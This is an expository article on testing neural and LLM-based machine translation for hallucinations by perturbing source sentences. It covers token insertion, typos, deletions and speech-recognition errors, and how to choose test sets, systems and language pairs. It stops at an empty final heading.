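# Measuring hallucination in machine translation under input perturbation across language pairs

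## What hallucination in machine translation is, and why testers alter the input

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Neural networks have done most of this work since the second half of the 2010s. Their mistakes are usually small, such as a wrong word, a missing clause or a garbled name, but occasionally they produce a sentence that has little or nothing to do with the input, which researchers call a hallucination. Hallucinations are rare on clean text, so researchers often test for them by making a small change to the input, such as a typo, a stray word or a capital letter, and checking whether a system that translated the original text adequately now hallucinates.

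Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) give an English-to-Chinese example in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. Their system correctly translated a passage saying that Republicans Abroad were not running a similar election and would have no delegates at the convention. They then dropped five letters, so that the passage began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election". An English reader can still understand this easily, but the new Chinese output was a notice that administrators may keep or delete any content in the comments under their jurisdiction. It reads like an ordinary website notice, so a Chinese reader who knew no English would have little reason to suspect that it is unrelated to the source.

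The source is the sentence a system has to translate, the output is the translation it produces, and a reference is a human translation of the same source. A perturbation is a small deliberate change to the source, such as dropping those five letters, that should leave a competent translation nearly unchanged.

### How a model writes a translation

Most dedicated translation systems are encoder-decoder models, networks that learn from large collections of translated sentence pairs. The text first goes through a splitter that cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the source tokens into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. The other part, the decoder, writes the output one token at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has already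 written. For a source x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial translations and chooses the best-scoring one at the end. With either method, a translation is complete when the decoder selects a special end marker.

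Every factor after the first depends on both the source and the words already written, and those words alone can be a strong guide to the next one. After "The staff were very friendly and", the word "helpful" is a good guess whatever the source was about. A decoder that has learned from millions of sentences can therefore keep producing fluent text when the source has little influence on it, so fluency is no evidence that the output came from the source. A bad opening can also lead to errors in everything after it.

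A large language model translates from a prompt that contains an instruction and the source text. It has learned to predict the next token mostly from ordinary text rather than translated pairs. The formula still applies, with x now standing for the whole prompt. But a general-purpose model can respond to a prompt with something other than a translation. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, report that a GPT model asked to translate into Vietnamese once replied that the sentence was English and so could not be translated.

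### What the failures look like

A detached hallucination is a fluent output with little or no relation to the source. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), a German-English system translated an invitation to go up to the rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Other outputs are only partly detached. The same system turned a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm into a remark about a hotel near the station in central Stockholm, keeping little of the original message beyond the city. Professional translators who labelled suspicious outputs for the study found 118 that were fully detached and 90 that were partly detached. A definition that required no relation at all to the source would exclude those 90.

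An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate output that wrongly repeats words or phrases. For example, one system translated a German sentence defining the term aporia as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

An off-target output is in the wrong language. Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, removed one space from "Christian Peace Action Groups", and their English-to-Chinese model output the English phrase "Christian Peaction Groups". Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a hallucination. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues include off-target text among the hallucinations of large language models, whereas Xu and colleagues discard any output that mostly copies the perturbed source. For this reason alone, two testers could report different totals for the same system on the same sentences.

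Ordinary translation errors do not count as hallucinations, even when they do damage. A wrong date or name is a failed attempt to translate something in the source, and an output that omits half the sentence may still translate the other half accurately. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins exclude both kinds of error.

### Natural and provoked hallucinations

Hallucinations are also classified by input. A natural hallucination occurs on an unaltered source sentence. A hallucination under perturbation is an extremely poor or unrelated output for a perturbed source sentence whose original version the system translated acceptably. Without checking the original translation, a tester would also count sentences that the system could never translate, so only sentences that pass this check are candidates.

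Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), who drew this distinction in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also argued that the two kinds have different causes. They suspected that memorization causes the provoked kind. They trained ten models on random subsets of a small German-English collection and measured how strongly each sentence was memorized by how much better the models trained on it translated it than the other models did. Then they put common words in front of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 others drawn at random. Of the memorized sentences, 51 produced a hallucination at least once, compared with one of the random sentences. The gap shrank to eight against four when the memorization measure counted only exact matches with the reference as successful translations.

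They attributed natural hallucinations to bad training data and tested this by adding mismatched sentence pairs. The type of mismatch affected the type of failure. For example, when a few source sentences appeared a thousand times each, always with a different, unrelated translation, the model became prone to oscillation on those sentences. They used only 160,000 training pairs, far fewer than commercial systems use, so the explanation may not fully apply to those systems. But if it is even partly right, a system's hallucination rate under perturbation is not just a magnified version of its natural rate.

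### Scores for comparing texts

Nobody can read every output in a large test, so testers rely on automatic scores.

BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. In perturbation tests, testers can also use it to compare a system's outputs before and after the input is changed. A value near zero means the two outputs share almost no wording.

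BLEU requires text to be divided into words, which is awkward for languages such as Chinese or Thai that do not put spaces between them. spBLEU avoids this problem by splitting all text into subword pieces with one shared tokenizer, then counting overlaps as BLEU does. Neither score measures meaning, so a good paraphrase can score badly on both.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is from the source, the output and a reference translation. Some versions, such as COMET-QE, work without the reference. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that COMET-QE caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as standard COMET, although it did about as well on milder errors.

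Sentence-embedding similarity doesn't require a reference translation. A multilingual encoder such as LaBSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar embeddings whatever their language. If an output's embedding is far from its source's, the output is probably about something else.

### Why researchers began to provoke the failure

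Finding hallucinations on clean text requires a lot of it because they are rare. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins started with about 1.3 million translations and used several detectors to select the most suspicious. Translators then checked 3,415 of these and found that only 294 were hallucinations, while 60% were correct translations. The study covered one language pair with plentiful training data. Earlier studies, some of which used noisier data or weaker models, had put the natural hallucination rate at 0.2 to 2%.

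Strange inputs were known to produce hallucinations much faster. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* recalls that Google's translator would invent text when given random strings of vowels or a single repeated Japanese character. Such nonsense has no correct translation, so it is hard to say what the system should have produced. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues at Google, applied the idea systematically to real sentences that had translations to compare against. Later work cites the paper as Lee et al., after its co-author Katherine Lee.

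*Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, describes the procedure. The team took German sentences from a 2016 public test set and kept those that the system translated acceptably into English. They inserted a single token into each sentence, trying several positions, and translated the result. The token was very common, very rare, somewhere in between or a punctuation mark. They counted a hallucination when almost no words matched, as measured by an adjusted BLEU score based only on single words and pairs of words. The summary gives the weights for these as 1.0 and 0.8, while *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which reused the score, gives 0.8 and 0.2. Both versions give single words more weight, so even a few shared words raise an output's score above the lowest range.

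The main system was a small version of GNMT, the recurrent network Google used for translation at the time. A recurrent network processes a sentence in order while updating a running memory. According to the summary, the team could make the system hallucinate on 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. They also tried a very small Transformer, the design that has since replaced recurrent networks in translation, and it hallucinated about 15% of the time.

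Because the testers had hundreds of tokens to try, the 73% is best understood as the share of sentences that some insertion could break, rather than the chance that one stray word ruins a translation. The systems were also weak. The small Transformer had a BLEU of 17.5 and the recurrent models were only slightly better, while the German-English system of Xu and colleagues scored 35 on a later test set. Shi and colleagues found a much lower failure rate using a different model, perturbation and way of counting. They took 351 English sentences from United Nations documents that their model translated well into Chinese, deleted each character in turn, and translated all 14,722 variants. Eighteen translations were severely wrong, and three of those were unrelated to the source. In one of the three, "Maternal breastfeeding" lost its first letter and became a line about raising funds for UN peacekeeping.

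The 2018 team also tried to reduce hallucination. They used standard regularization methods and redesigned the decoder to make it more stable, but one of the redesigns made hallucination considerably worse. Data augmentation helped most. They added a perturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set. The protection was strongest against the kinds of token and the positions that had appeared in training. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the related point that a developer has to know which hallucinations a model produces before choosing the right augmentation. This matters for testers too, because a system trained on typos may pass a typo test and still fail when the change is a stray word.

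Besides being faster, provoking the failure gives the tester matched pairs, each with a good and a bad output from the same model for nearly the same sentence. Xu and colleagues perturbed 50,000 sentences and obtained 2,200 such pairs, which let them compare what happened inside the model in the two cases. The outputs alone are not enough to determine why a model collapsed. It could be inattentive to its input, or it could depend heavily on the token that changed. *CipherDAug* (2022), a paper on training data for translation, nevertheless takes a drastic change after a small perturbation to imply that the model is inattentive.

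Guerreiro, Voita and Martins object more generally that artificial settings amplify the problem and that detectors developed in those settings may not work on clean text. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to know how often users meet a hallucination. It matters less when comparing systems or languages under identical stress, where some amplification is intended.

### From one language pair to many

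Most of this early evidence comes from German, English and Chinese. A language pair is a source language and a target language, in that order, so English to Welsh and Welsh to English are two pairs, and a model may be reliable in one but not the other. Shi and colleagues found such a difference even between two languages with plenty of data. Their smaller models made severe errors on 0.12% of one-character deletions when translating from English to Chinese and on 0.05% from Chinese to English.

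Languages also differ in resource level, which is low, mid or high depending on how much training text exists for them. German is high-resource, while Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues treat Tamil as low-resource. For pairs without English, they use the level of the lower-resource language. This makes sense because plenty of French text does little to help a model translate between French and a language it has hardly been trained on.

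Before their study, work on translation hallucinations had concentrated on small models for a single high-resource language pair that included English. They perturbed English sentences and used multilingual models to translate them into 31 languages. Most of the wider research on corrupted input to language models still centred on English as of October 2025, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025).

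## Choosing the changes to make to the source text

Xu and colleagues altered their English source sentences by adding a stray token at the start, misspelling some words, or capitalizing some words. They chose these three changes because earlier researchers had seen each one cause severe errors. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues used the same three in their multilingual study, and later added errors from a speech recognizer. Shi and colleagues deleted single characters and single words.

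The table shows these changes made to a sentence from FLORES, a test set of Wikipedia sentences with translations in 101 languages. The version with the stray "it" comes from the multilingual study, where it led a GPT model to refuse to translate into Vietnamese. The other altered versions are illustrations.

| Change | Text the system receives |
|---|---|
| None | Luxembourg has a long history but its independence dates from 1839. |
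| Token at the start | it Luxembourg has a long history but its independence dates from 1839. |
| Misspelling, letters deleted | Luxemburg has a log history but its indepedence dates from 1839. |
| Misspelling, letter replaced | Luxembourg has a long histoty but its independence dates from 1839. |
| Title-casing | Luxembourg has a Long history but its independence Dates from 1839. |
| Word deleted | Luxembourg has a long history but its dates from 1839. |
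| Speech recognition | Luxembourg has a long history but it's independents dates from 1839. |

### Inserting a token at the start

The 2018 Google study used four groups of tokens: 100 common, 100 mid-frequency and 100 rare tokens, according to the online summary *Hallucination*, plus punctuation marks. The team inserted tokens at the beginning of the sentence, at the end, just before the end and at a random point in the middle.

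Later testers mostly added tokens only at the beginning of the source text. Raunak and colleagues chose that position because they read the 2018 results as showing that it caused hallucinations most reliably, and Xu and colleagues followed them. The online summary contradicts itself, first describing the beginning as the position that produced the fewest hallucinations and later describing a common token at the beginning as the most reliable trigger. Both later teams read the paper the second way, so the first statement is probably a mistake.

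Adding the stray word at the start of the sentence also has practical advantages. It leaves the original sentence intact, whereas a word added in the middle can split a phrase or change what a neighbouring word means. The tester also doesn't need to find word boundaries in Chinese or Thai.

The choice of token varies more. Xu and colleagues kept all four groups, including rare tokens. Raunak and colleagues sampled 30 tokens from the 100 most common, reasoning that these are the most plausible accidental insertions. They inserted whole words instead of the word fragments a model's tokenizer produces. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues picked at random from punctuation and the 50 most frequent tokens in the test set.

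The share of sentences that hallucinate depends heavily on how many tokens the tester tries on each one. Raunak and colleagues' memorization experiment tried 30 insertions on each of 100 memorized sentences. Of those sentences, 51 hallucinated at least once, but only 431 of the 3,000 insertions (14%) caused a hallucination. A tester who tries a single token per sentence should expect a rate of roughly 14%.

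### How many letters and capitals to change

Xu and colleagues misspelled words by deleting characters with a probability of 0.1. Guerreiro and colleagues changed characters with a probability of 0.01, using ButterFingers, a tool that imitates clumsy typing. Their examples include "humams" for "humans" and "landnng" for "landing".

If both settings apply to every character, a sentence of 120 characters loses 12 letters on average under the first recipe and has 1.2 letters replaced under the second. The difference also affects how many sentences escape unchanged. When each of n characters changes independently with probability p, the chance that none of them changes is

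(1 − p)ⁿ

If each character is misspelled with probability p, a 120-character sentence has about a 3 in a million chance of staying unchanged at p = 0.1, but a 30% chance at p = 0.01. An unchanged sentence doesn't test the effect of misspellings, and counting it in the denominator lowers the hallucination rate. Guerreiro and colleagues made sure that title-casing always changed at least one word, but they describe no such safeguard for misspellings. A tester can avoid the problem by redrawing the misspellings until the sentence changes.

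The real gap between the two studies may be much smaller than tenfold. Xu and colleagues' passage about Republicans Abroad has 159 characters. At a probability of 0.1 per character, it should have lost about 16, but it lost five, each from a different word. The passage has 25 words, so a 10% chance per word would predict two or three deletions, which is closer to five. One example is not enough to confirm this, especially as they may have picked it for being easy to read. But if the probability did apply to words, a 120-character sentence with 20 words would lose about two letters, less than twice the number that the multilingual study changed. A tester who reports "probability 0.1" should therefore say what the probability applies to, and ideally publish the altered sentences.

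Both teams title-cased each word with a probability of 0.1. In the Luxembourg sentence, only nine words can change, because "Luxembourg" already has a capital and "1839" has no letters. There is a 39% chance that all nine stay the same, so the safeguard matters here.

Readers barely notice a stray capital, but many models treat "Long" and "long" as different tokens and have to learn that they mean the same thing. Odd capitals are also common in real text, such as headlines and legal notices. Xu and colleagues show an unaltered German sentence, written entirely in capitals, about everyone's right to choose an occupation and a place of training. Their German-English system turned it into capitalized nonsense about the privacy of claims and "EXTRAINING STANDARDS".

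### Deleting a character or a word

Shi and colleagues deleted each character in turn and then each word, so anyone who repeats the procedure on the same sentences gets the same variants. For each translation direction, they trained two models that read text one character at a time, one on a million sentence pairs from United Nations documents and the other on ten million. They then read the lowest-scoring outputs and picked out the severe errors, which were outputs unrelated to the source, English text copied instead of translated, and translations with large parts missing.

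| Direction and training pairs | Deleted | Variants | Severe errors | Unrelated to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, 1 million | Character | 14,722 | 18 (0.12%) | 3 |
| English to Chinese, 10 million | Character | 30,079 | 33 (0.11%) | 0 |
| Chinese to English, 1 million | Character | 11,093 | 6 (0.05%) | 1 |
| Chinese to English, 10 million | Character | 14,031 | 1 (0.007%) | 0 |
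| English to Chinese, 1 million | Word | 2,521 | 8 (0.32%) | 5 |
| English to Chinese, 10 million | Word | 4,945 | 9 (0.18%) | 2 |
| Chinese to English, 1 million | Word | 6,666 | 8 (0.12%) | 6 |
| Chinese to English, 10 million | Word | 8,461 | 10 (0.12%) | 9 |

Deleting a word led to hallucinations more often than deleting a character, and the gap was widest for unrelated outputs. Across the four models, 22 of 22,593 word deletions produced an unrelated output, compared with 4 of 69,925 character deletions. That is about 17 times the rate, although the counts are small.

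In 43 of the 58 severe errors after a character deletion, an English-to-Chinese model instead copied English text into its output. Shi and colleagues traced this to names that the Chinese training texts leave in English. When they removed the training pairs with English on the Chinese side and retrained the smaller model, the copying disappeared. Copying also accounts for the difference between the directions. Without the copied outputs, the smaller models made severe errors on 0.05% of character deletions in each direction. Shi and colleagues had expected Chinese sources to be more fragile, because one Chinese character carries more information than one English letter.

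Word deletion, however, often removes something the translator needs. Without "independence", readers of the Luxembourg sentence can no longer tell what began in 1839, and a good human translation would change too. The average BLEU of the smaller English-to-Chinese model fell from 0.77 to 0.66 when a character was missing and to 0.48 when a word was missing, and some of that extra loss comes from correctly translating a different sentence. An output about an unrelated subject is still a failure, but a low score alone is weaker evidence of one. Testers who delete words could choose only those that a reader can easily restore, such as articles.

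### Errors from speech recognition

Many translation systems receive their text from a speech recognizer, so recognition errors are a realistic source of perturbations. Guerreiro and colleagues used FLEURS, a set of recordings of the FLORES sentences. They transcribed the English recordings with a small English-only version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, and gave the transcripts to the translation systems. Because FLORES contains the correct text, they could compare the translation of each transcript with the translation of the original sentence.

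They discarded transcripts with a word error rate above 100%, about 3% of the total, because these were no longer minor changes. The word error rate compares a transcript with the correct text:

word error rate = 100 × (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct text

Word error rate can exceed 100% because a recognizer can add any number of extra words. In the table's example, two of eleven words are wrong, a rate of 18%. That sentence would be discarded only if it had at least twelve errors. The cutoff removes the worst transcripts but keeps transcripts with half their words wrong, which few people would call a minor change. A lower cutoff would fit the definition of a perturbation better, and grouping the results by word error rate would show how much the failures depend on bad transcripts.

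Recognizers also make different mistakes from typists. They often replace a word with another that sounds similar, as *Large Language Model Should Understand Pinyin for Chinese ASR Error Correction* (2024) points out. A typo usually produces a non-word, which signals that something is wrong, but "independents" is a real word with a different meaning. A system that translates it literally has made no mistake of its own, so an output should count as a hallucination only if it also no longer reflects the rest of the source sentence.

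Testing with speech recognition errors requires recordings of the test sentences, which are often unavailable. Guerreiro and colleagues had none for the newer test sets they used as a check, so they left speech recognition errors out of that check. Recognizers also tend to be worse at languages with little training data, so a high hallucination rate for a source language other than English could come from poor transcripts instead of a fragile translation model.

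### Why the yields are not rates

Of the 2,200 hallucinations that Xu and colleagues collected from 50,000 sentences, 1,307 came from inserting a token, 623 from misspelling and 270 from title-casing. We cannot infer how often each change causes hallucinations by dividing these counts by 50,000, which would give 2.6%, 1.2% and 0.5%.

Only candidate sentences could count toward the totals, but Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 50,000 sentences qualified or how many altered versions of each they tried. If they inserted one token from each of their four groups, insertion had four chances for every one that misspelling had, which alone might explain its larger total. They also used only 30-token source sentences from the model's training data, where memorized sentences may be unusually sensitive to changes.

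The totals show that all three changes work and that insertion is a productive way to collect examples, which was the purpose. Ranking the changes by danger would require trying each one the same number of times on the same candidates.

### Whether the meaning survives

The test is fair only if a competent reader can still understand the altered sentence. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) checked this in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* with a German version of a well-known internet joke in which the letters inside each word are jumbled. A German speaker who had never seen the joke translated it without trouble. Three translation systems failed, and one produced the circular claim that Cambridge University is one of the most important features of Cambridge University.

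In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked two altered versions of each of 4,200 French test questions. Two language models judged whether each altered version kept the information needed to answer the question. Three people with good French then reviewed the 26 items on which one of the models had raised a problem or given an unusable answer, along with a random 5% of the rest. Only four items needed replacing. These were multiple-choice questions, but the same check would work for a translation test.

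Changing a single letter can change the meaning of the source text. In the table, "long" has become "log", and "log history" is a real phrase in computing, so a translation about computer records would be defensible. Yu and colleagues excluded a list of edits that turn one word into another, and never altered numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* also leaves numbers unchanged, including number words such as "three". This makes sense for translation, because a model that receives "1893" instead of "1839" should keep the wrong date.

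Sometimes the output shows that the model could read the altered text even when it fails to translate it. When Guerreiro and colleagues asked a GPT model to translate a misspelled English sentence about sharks into Lithuanian, it produced a Lithuanian instruction to translate the sentence, followed by the English text with both typos corrected.

### Whether the errors resemble real ones

Writers make errors other than typos. Belinkov and Bisk collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and from the writing of language learners. The French errors were mostly wrong accents, confusions between words that sound the same, and wrong verb endings. Learners of Czech mixed up consonants such as s and z, chose wrong inflections and used colloquial forms. Randomly deleting letters will rarely produce any of these errors.

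Genuine misspellings and artificial typos both badly damaged the systems of the time. One German-English system scored 34.2 BLEU on clean text and 10.7 when Belinkov and Bisk replaced words with genuine misspellings. It scored 3.4 when they swapped two letters in every word of four letters or more, and 0.6 when they replaced one letter in every word with a neighbouring key. They had genuine misspellings for only about 40% of the German test words, while the keyboard typos changed every word, so these scores do not show that genuine misspellings are less harmful.

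Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, measured how the proportion of misspelled tokens affects translation quality. Their German-English model fell from 34.2 BLEU to 32.7 when genuine misspellings affected 2.4% of the tokens, to 27.9 at 9.7%, and to 12.5 at 39%. A small proportion of misspellings thus lowers quality only slightly on average, which makes it suitable for testing for rare, severe failures in otherwise good translation.

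Training experiments provide better evidence on whether artificial errors can substitute for real ones. Belinkov and Bisk trained a French-English model on artificial keyboard typos, and it scored 29.8 on those typos but only 13.2 on real errors. A model trained on real errors scored 27.5 on real errors and 5.3 on the typos.

Karpukhin and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training on a mixture of random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. Their model's score on heavily misspelled German rose from 12.5 to 23.3, although the model had seen no genuine errors. Deletion contributed most, and leaving it out lowered the score by 8.4 points. They suspect that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between the remaining letters. This gives some support for using deletion as the default misspelling in a hallucination test. But their model built its words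 from characters, and they measured average quality rather than hallucinations, and the two may not change together. Shi and colleagues found that large drops in average BLEU did not bring correspondingly large increases in severe errors.

The training mixture made almost no difference on posts from Reddit. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that misspellings are not especially common there, and that new words, emoticons and shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique" cause more of the difficulty. A test based on typos therefore does not cover informal writing.

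### Source languages with other scripts and keyboards

Title-casing has no effect in Arabic, Hindi, Chinese or Japanese, which have no capital letters, and it changes less in German, which already capitalizes every noun. Typing errors also depend on the keyboard layout. Researchers have recently built error generators for several languages, though mainly to test large language models on tasks other than translation.

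MulTypo, the typo generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, has the widest language coverage. It uses the keyboard layouts of twelve languages, including Armenian, Bengali, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil. It first picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words contain more typos. Within the word, it favours later letters. It then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts an extra letter, deletes one, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, since such swaps usually happen when the hands are out of sync.

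To test whether modelling the keyboard was worthwhile, the researchers asked speakers to judge sentences with MulTypo's errors and sentences with errors that ignored the keyboard. English speakers found on average 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 for the simpler method. MulTypo did significantly better in all twelve languages except Arabic. The choice of method affected translation quality only when typos were frequent. With typos in 10% of words, a small Gemma model scored 35.4 on FLORES with MulTypo's errors and 35.5 with the simpler ones. At 70%, the scores were 29.7 and 24.2. A tester who makes only one or two changes per sentence may therefore lose little by using a simple generator, at least when measuring average quality.

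For French, Yu and colleagues imitate three habits: leaving out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), leaving out accents ("ecole" for "école"), and hitting a neighbouring key on the French AZERTY keyboard. They make a light and a heavy version of each sentence, and the heavy version keeps every change from the light one. This design could be useful in a translation test. If an output collapses only in the heavy version, the added changes must have caused the collapse. If the two versions were randomised independently, they would differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

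MulTypo does not support Chinese, because most people type Chinese by entering the pronunciation in Latin letters and choosing from a list of characters. Japanese typing works in a similar way, and a small slip can have large effects. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulate these errors with a program that converts a word to Latin letters, swaps or replaces some of them, and converts the result back to Japanese script. The word for participation, typed "sanka", becomes "sanak" after one swap, and the conversion turns this into two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

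Such an error may be realistic but too destructive for a hallucination test, because the reader sees only the converted text and may be unable to guess the original word. Mibayashi and Ohshima also imitate the choice of a wrong word with the same pronunciation, so that "participation" becomes "oxidation". A translation that mentions oxidation would then be accurate. Speech recognition causes the same difficulty.

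Another of their changes is much safer because it preserves the meaning. Japanese text can contain Latin letters and digits in a normal or a wide form, and replacing one form with the other gives the model different tokens. In this way it closely resembles title-casing. In their multiple-choice tests, it had little effect on accuracy, unlike swapping and replacing letters.

So no set of changes is equally severe in every source language. Guerreiro and colleagues avoided this problem by always translating out of English, so that they could use the same kinds of change for all 31 target languages. As a result, their perturbation results cover typing errors only in English.

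## Choosing the language pairs, test sentences and systems

If a model hallucinates more often when translating into Welsh than into French, the language may be the reason, but the Welsh test may also have used harder sentences or a different decoding method. To rule out these other explanations, a tester gives the model the same source sentences with the same changes for every pair and keeps the decoding settings fixed. Decoding alone can make a large difference, as it did between greedy decoding and beam search in the 2018 Google study. The tester should also state each language's resource level, so that readers can separate the effect of scarce training data from other differences between languages.

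### The test sentences

FLORES-101 meets the first requirement. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe taking 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's non-fiction) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professional translators then translated them into every other language. A separate company scored the translations, and a language entered the set only if its translations scored at least 90 out of 100. The team also rejected work that looked copied from a commercial translation engine, since such references would give that engine an unfair advantage.

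The set has three parts: 997 sentences for tuning a system (dev), 1,012 for testing during development (devtest), and 992 that the team kept behind an evaluation server. Guerreiro and colleagues combined the first two parts, for a total of 2,009 sentences. The hidden part is less useful here because testers need to see a sentence to add misspellings to it.

Since every sentence exists in every language, a tester can alter the English text once and use it for all the pairs. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because Guerreiro and colleagues kept only sentences that the models translated well and chose them separately for each pair, so the final sample differs between pairs. For a stricter comparison, a tester could also report the results for sentences that qualify in every pair, if enough remain.

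The sentences average 21 words and come from edited prose, so they contain little slang or chat. The 2,009 sentences come from only 562 articles, with about three to five consecutive sentences from each, so they are not fully independent.

Few other test sets offer the same content in many languages. TICO-19 does so for 36 languages, but its subject is COVID-19. Guerreiro and colleagues used 2,100 of its sentences to look for natural hallucinations in medical text. WMT, an annual translation conference, publishes test sets of news and other text, but these usually differ between language pairs.

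### The systems

Guerreiro and colleagues mainly tested M2M-100, a family of encoder-decoder models that translate directly between any two of 100 languages. Its developers, Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (*Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, 2020), collected 7.5 billion sentence pairs by searching web text for sentences with matching meanings. Searching every combination of languages would have taken too much computation, so they sorted the languages into 14 groups, mostly by family, and searched for pairs within each group. They also chose one to three "bridge" languages per group, usually those with the most text, and searched for pairs among all 26 bridges. Finally, they searched for pairs between English and every other language.

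The three models have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. All three were trained on the same sentence pairs, so comparing them shows the effect of size fairly directly.

The fourth translation model, SMaLL100, has only 330 million parameters. Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *SMaLL-100*, made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, in this case the 12-billion-parameter M2M-100. Training minimized the sum of two losses:

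L = L_CE + α × L_KD

The first loss, L_CE, is low when the small model gives a high probability to each correct token of the training translation. The second, L_KD, is low when the small model's next-token probabilities are close to the large model's. The weight α is also learned during training.

SMaLL100's training data was also more balanced across languages. Mohammadshahi and colleagues drew 100,000 sentence pairs for each language pair, repeating some where they had fewer. The total was about 456 million sentence pairs, less than 6% of M2M-100's data. SMaLL100 has 12 encoder layers but only three decoder layers, while the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 has 12 of each. The marker for the output language goes to the encoder instead of the decoder.

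SMaLL100 therefore differs from its teacher in size, design, data balance and training method. If it hallucinates less, we cannot tell from the comparison which difference is responsible. Mohammadshahi and colleagues also trained a model with the same design and balanced data as SMaLL100, but without imitating the teacher. On FLORES-101 pairs involving a low-resource language, it averaged 8.4 spBLEU, compared with 10.7 for SMaLL100. Including such a model in a hallucination test would help separate the effect of imitation from the effects of the other differences.

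All four models used beam search, keeping four partial translations at each step. Guerreiro and colleagues also tested two GPT models using the default settings of OpenAI's API, which choose tokens partly at random. They explain in their preprint that always choosing the most probable token had caused server errors, particularly for low-resource languages. The difference in decoding may therefore account for part of any gap between the GPT models and the others.

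### The 31 language pairs

For the perturbation test, Guerreiro and colleagues translated from English into M2M-100's bridge languages, except Tamil, which had too few good translations to test. They added some low-resource languages because most of the bridge languages have plenty of text.

The resource levels follow Goyal and colleagues, who counted each language's sentence pairs with English in OPUS, a public collection of translated text. Guerreiro and colleagues merged the original "very low" level, for languages with fewer than 100,000 pairs, into "low".

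| Resource level | Sentence pairs with English | Target languages |
|---|---|---|
| Low (7) | Up to 1 million | Afrikaans, Asturian, Croatian, Occitan, Swahili, Tagalog, Welsh |
| Mid (19) | 1 to 100 million | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Finnish, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Hungarian, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Lithuanian, Persian, Polish, Swedish, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| High (5) | Over 100 million | French, German, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish |

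This sample does not represent the world's languages, or even those in FLORES-101. When Goyal and colleagues grouped 99 languages by resource level, 55 were low or very low, compared with only 7 of the 31 here. If models hallucinate more in low-resource languages, a single average over the 31 pairs will understate how often a model hallucinates across all the languages it supports. Reporting an average for each resource level avoids this problem.

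The levels are rough. Occitan has about 5,000 sentence pairs in OPUS and Welsh has 826,000, yet both count as low. M2M-100 learned from mined web text as well as OPUS, and *Defining Boundaries* (2024), which adapted the smallest M2M-100 model to new subjects, notes the lack of information on how much text M2M-100's developers mined for each language.

Croatian is the clearest misfit in the low-resource group. It was placed there because OPUS had only 42,200 sentence pairs at the time, but the largest M2M-100 model translates into it about as well as into Czech. The model's COMET scores on FLORES-101 were 88.8 for Croatian, 88.7 for Czech and 71.2 for Welsh. The group has only seven languages, so if Croatian had a hallucination rate of zero, removing it would raise the group's average rate by a sixth. A tester can guard against this by publishing the rate for every language and checking whether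 the group averages depend on one or two of them.

### What an English source leaves out

Models have probably seen far more misspelled English than misspelled Swahili, so they may cope better with misspelled English. A test that always translates from English also omits translation into English and between two other languages, such as Romanian and Armenian.

Guerreiro and colleagues looked for natural hallucinations, which occur on unaltered text, in 64 directions to and from English and 25 without it. They found them more often when translating out of English than into it. The perturbation test may therefore cover the riskier direction, but its rates may not apply to the reverse direction.

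FLORES-101 supports 10,100 language pairs, so it is easy to swap the source and target. But every non-English source sentence is a translation, which can be more literal or awkward than text originally written in that language. Goyal and colleagues expected this to matter little for low-resource languages, where systems still made many severe mistakes, but that argument is weaker for better systems. Translating into English has another drawback, because the reference is the original sentence from a public website, and a large language model may well have read it.

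### Has the model seen the test?

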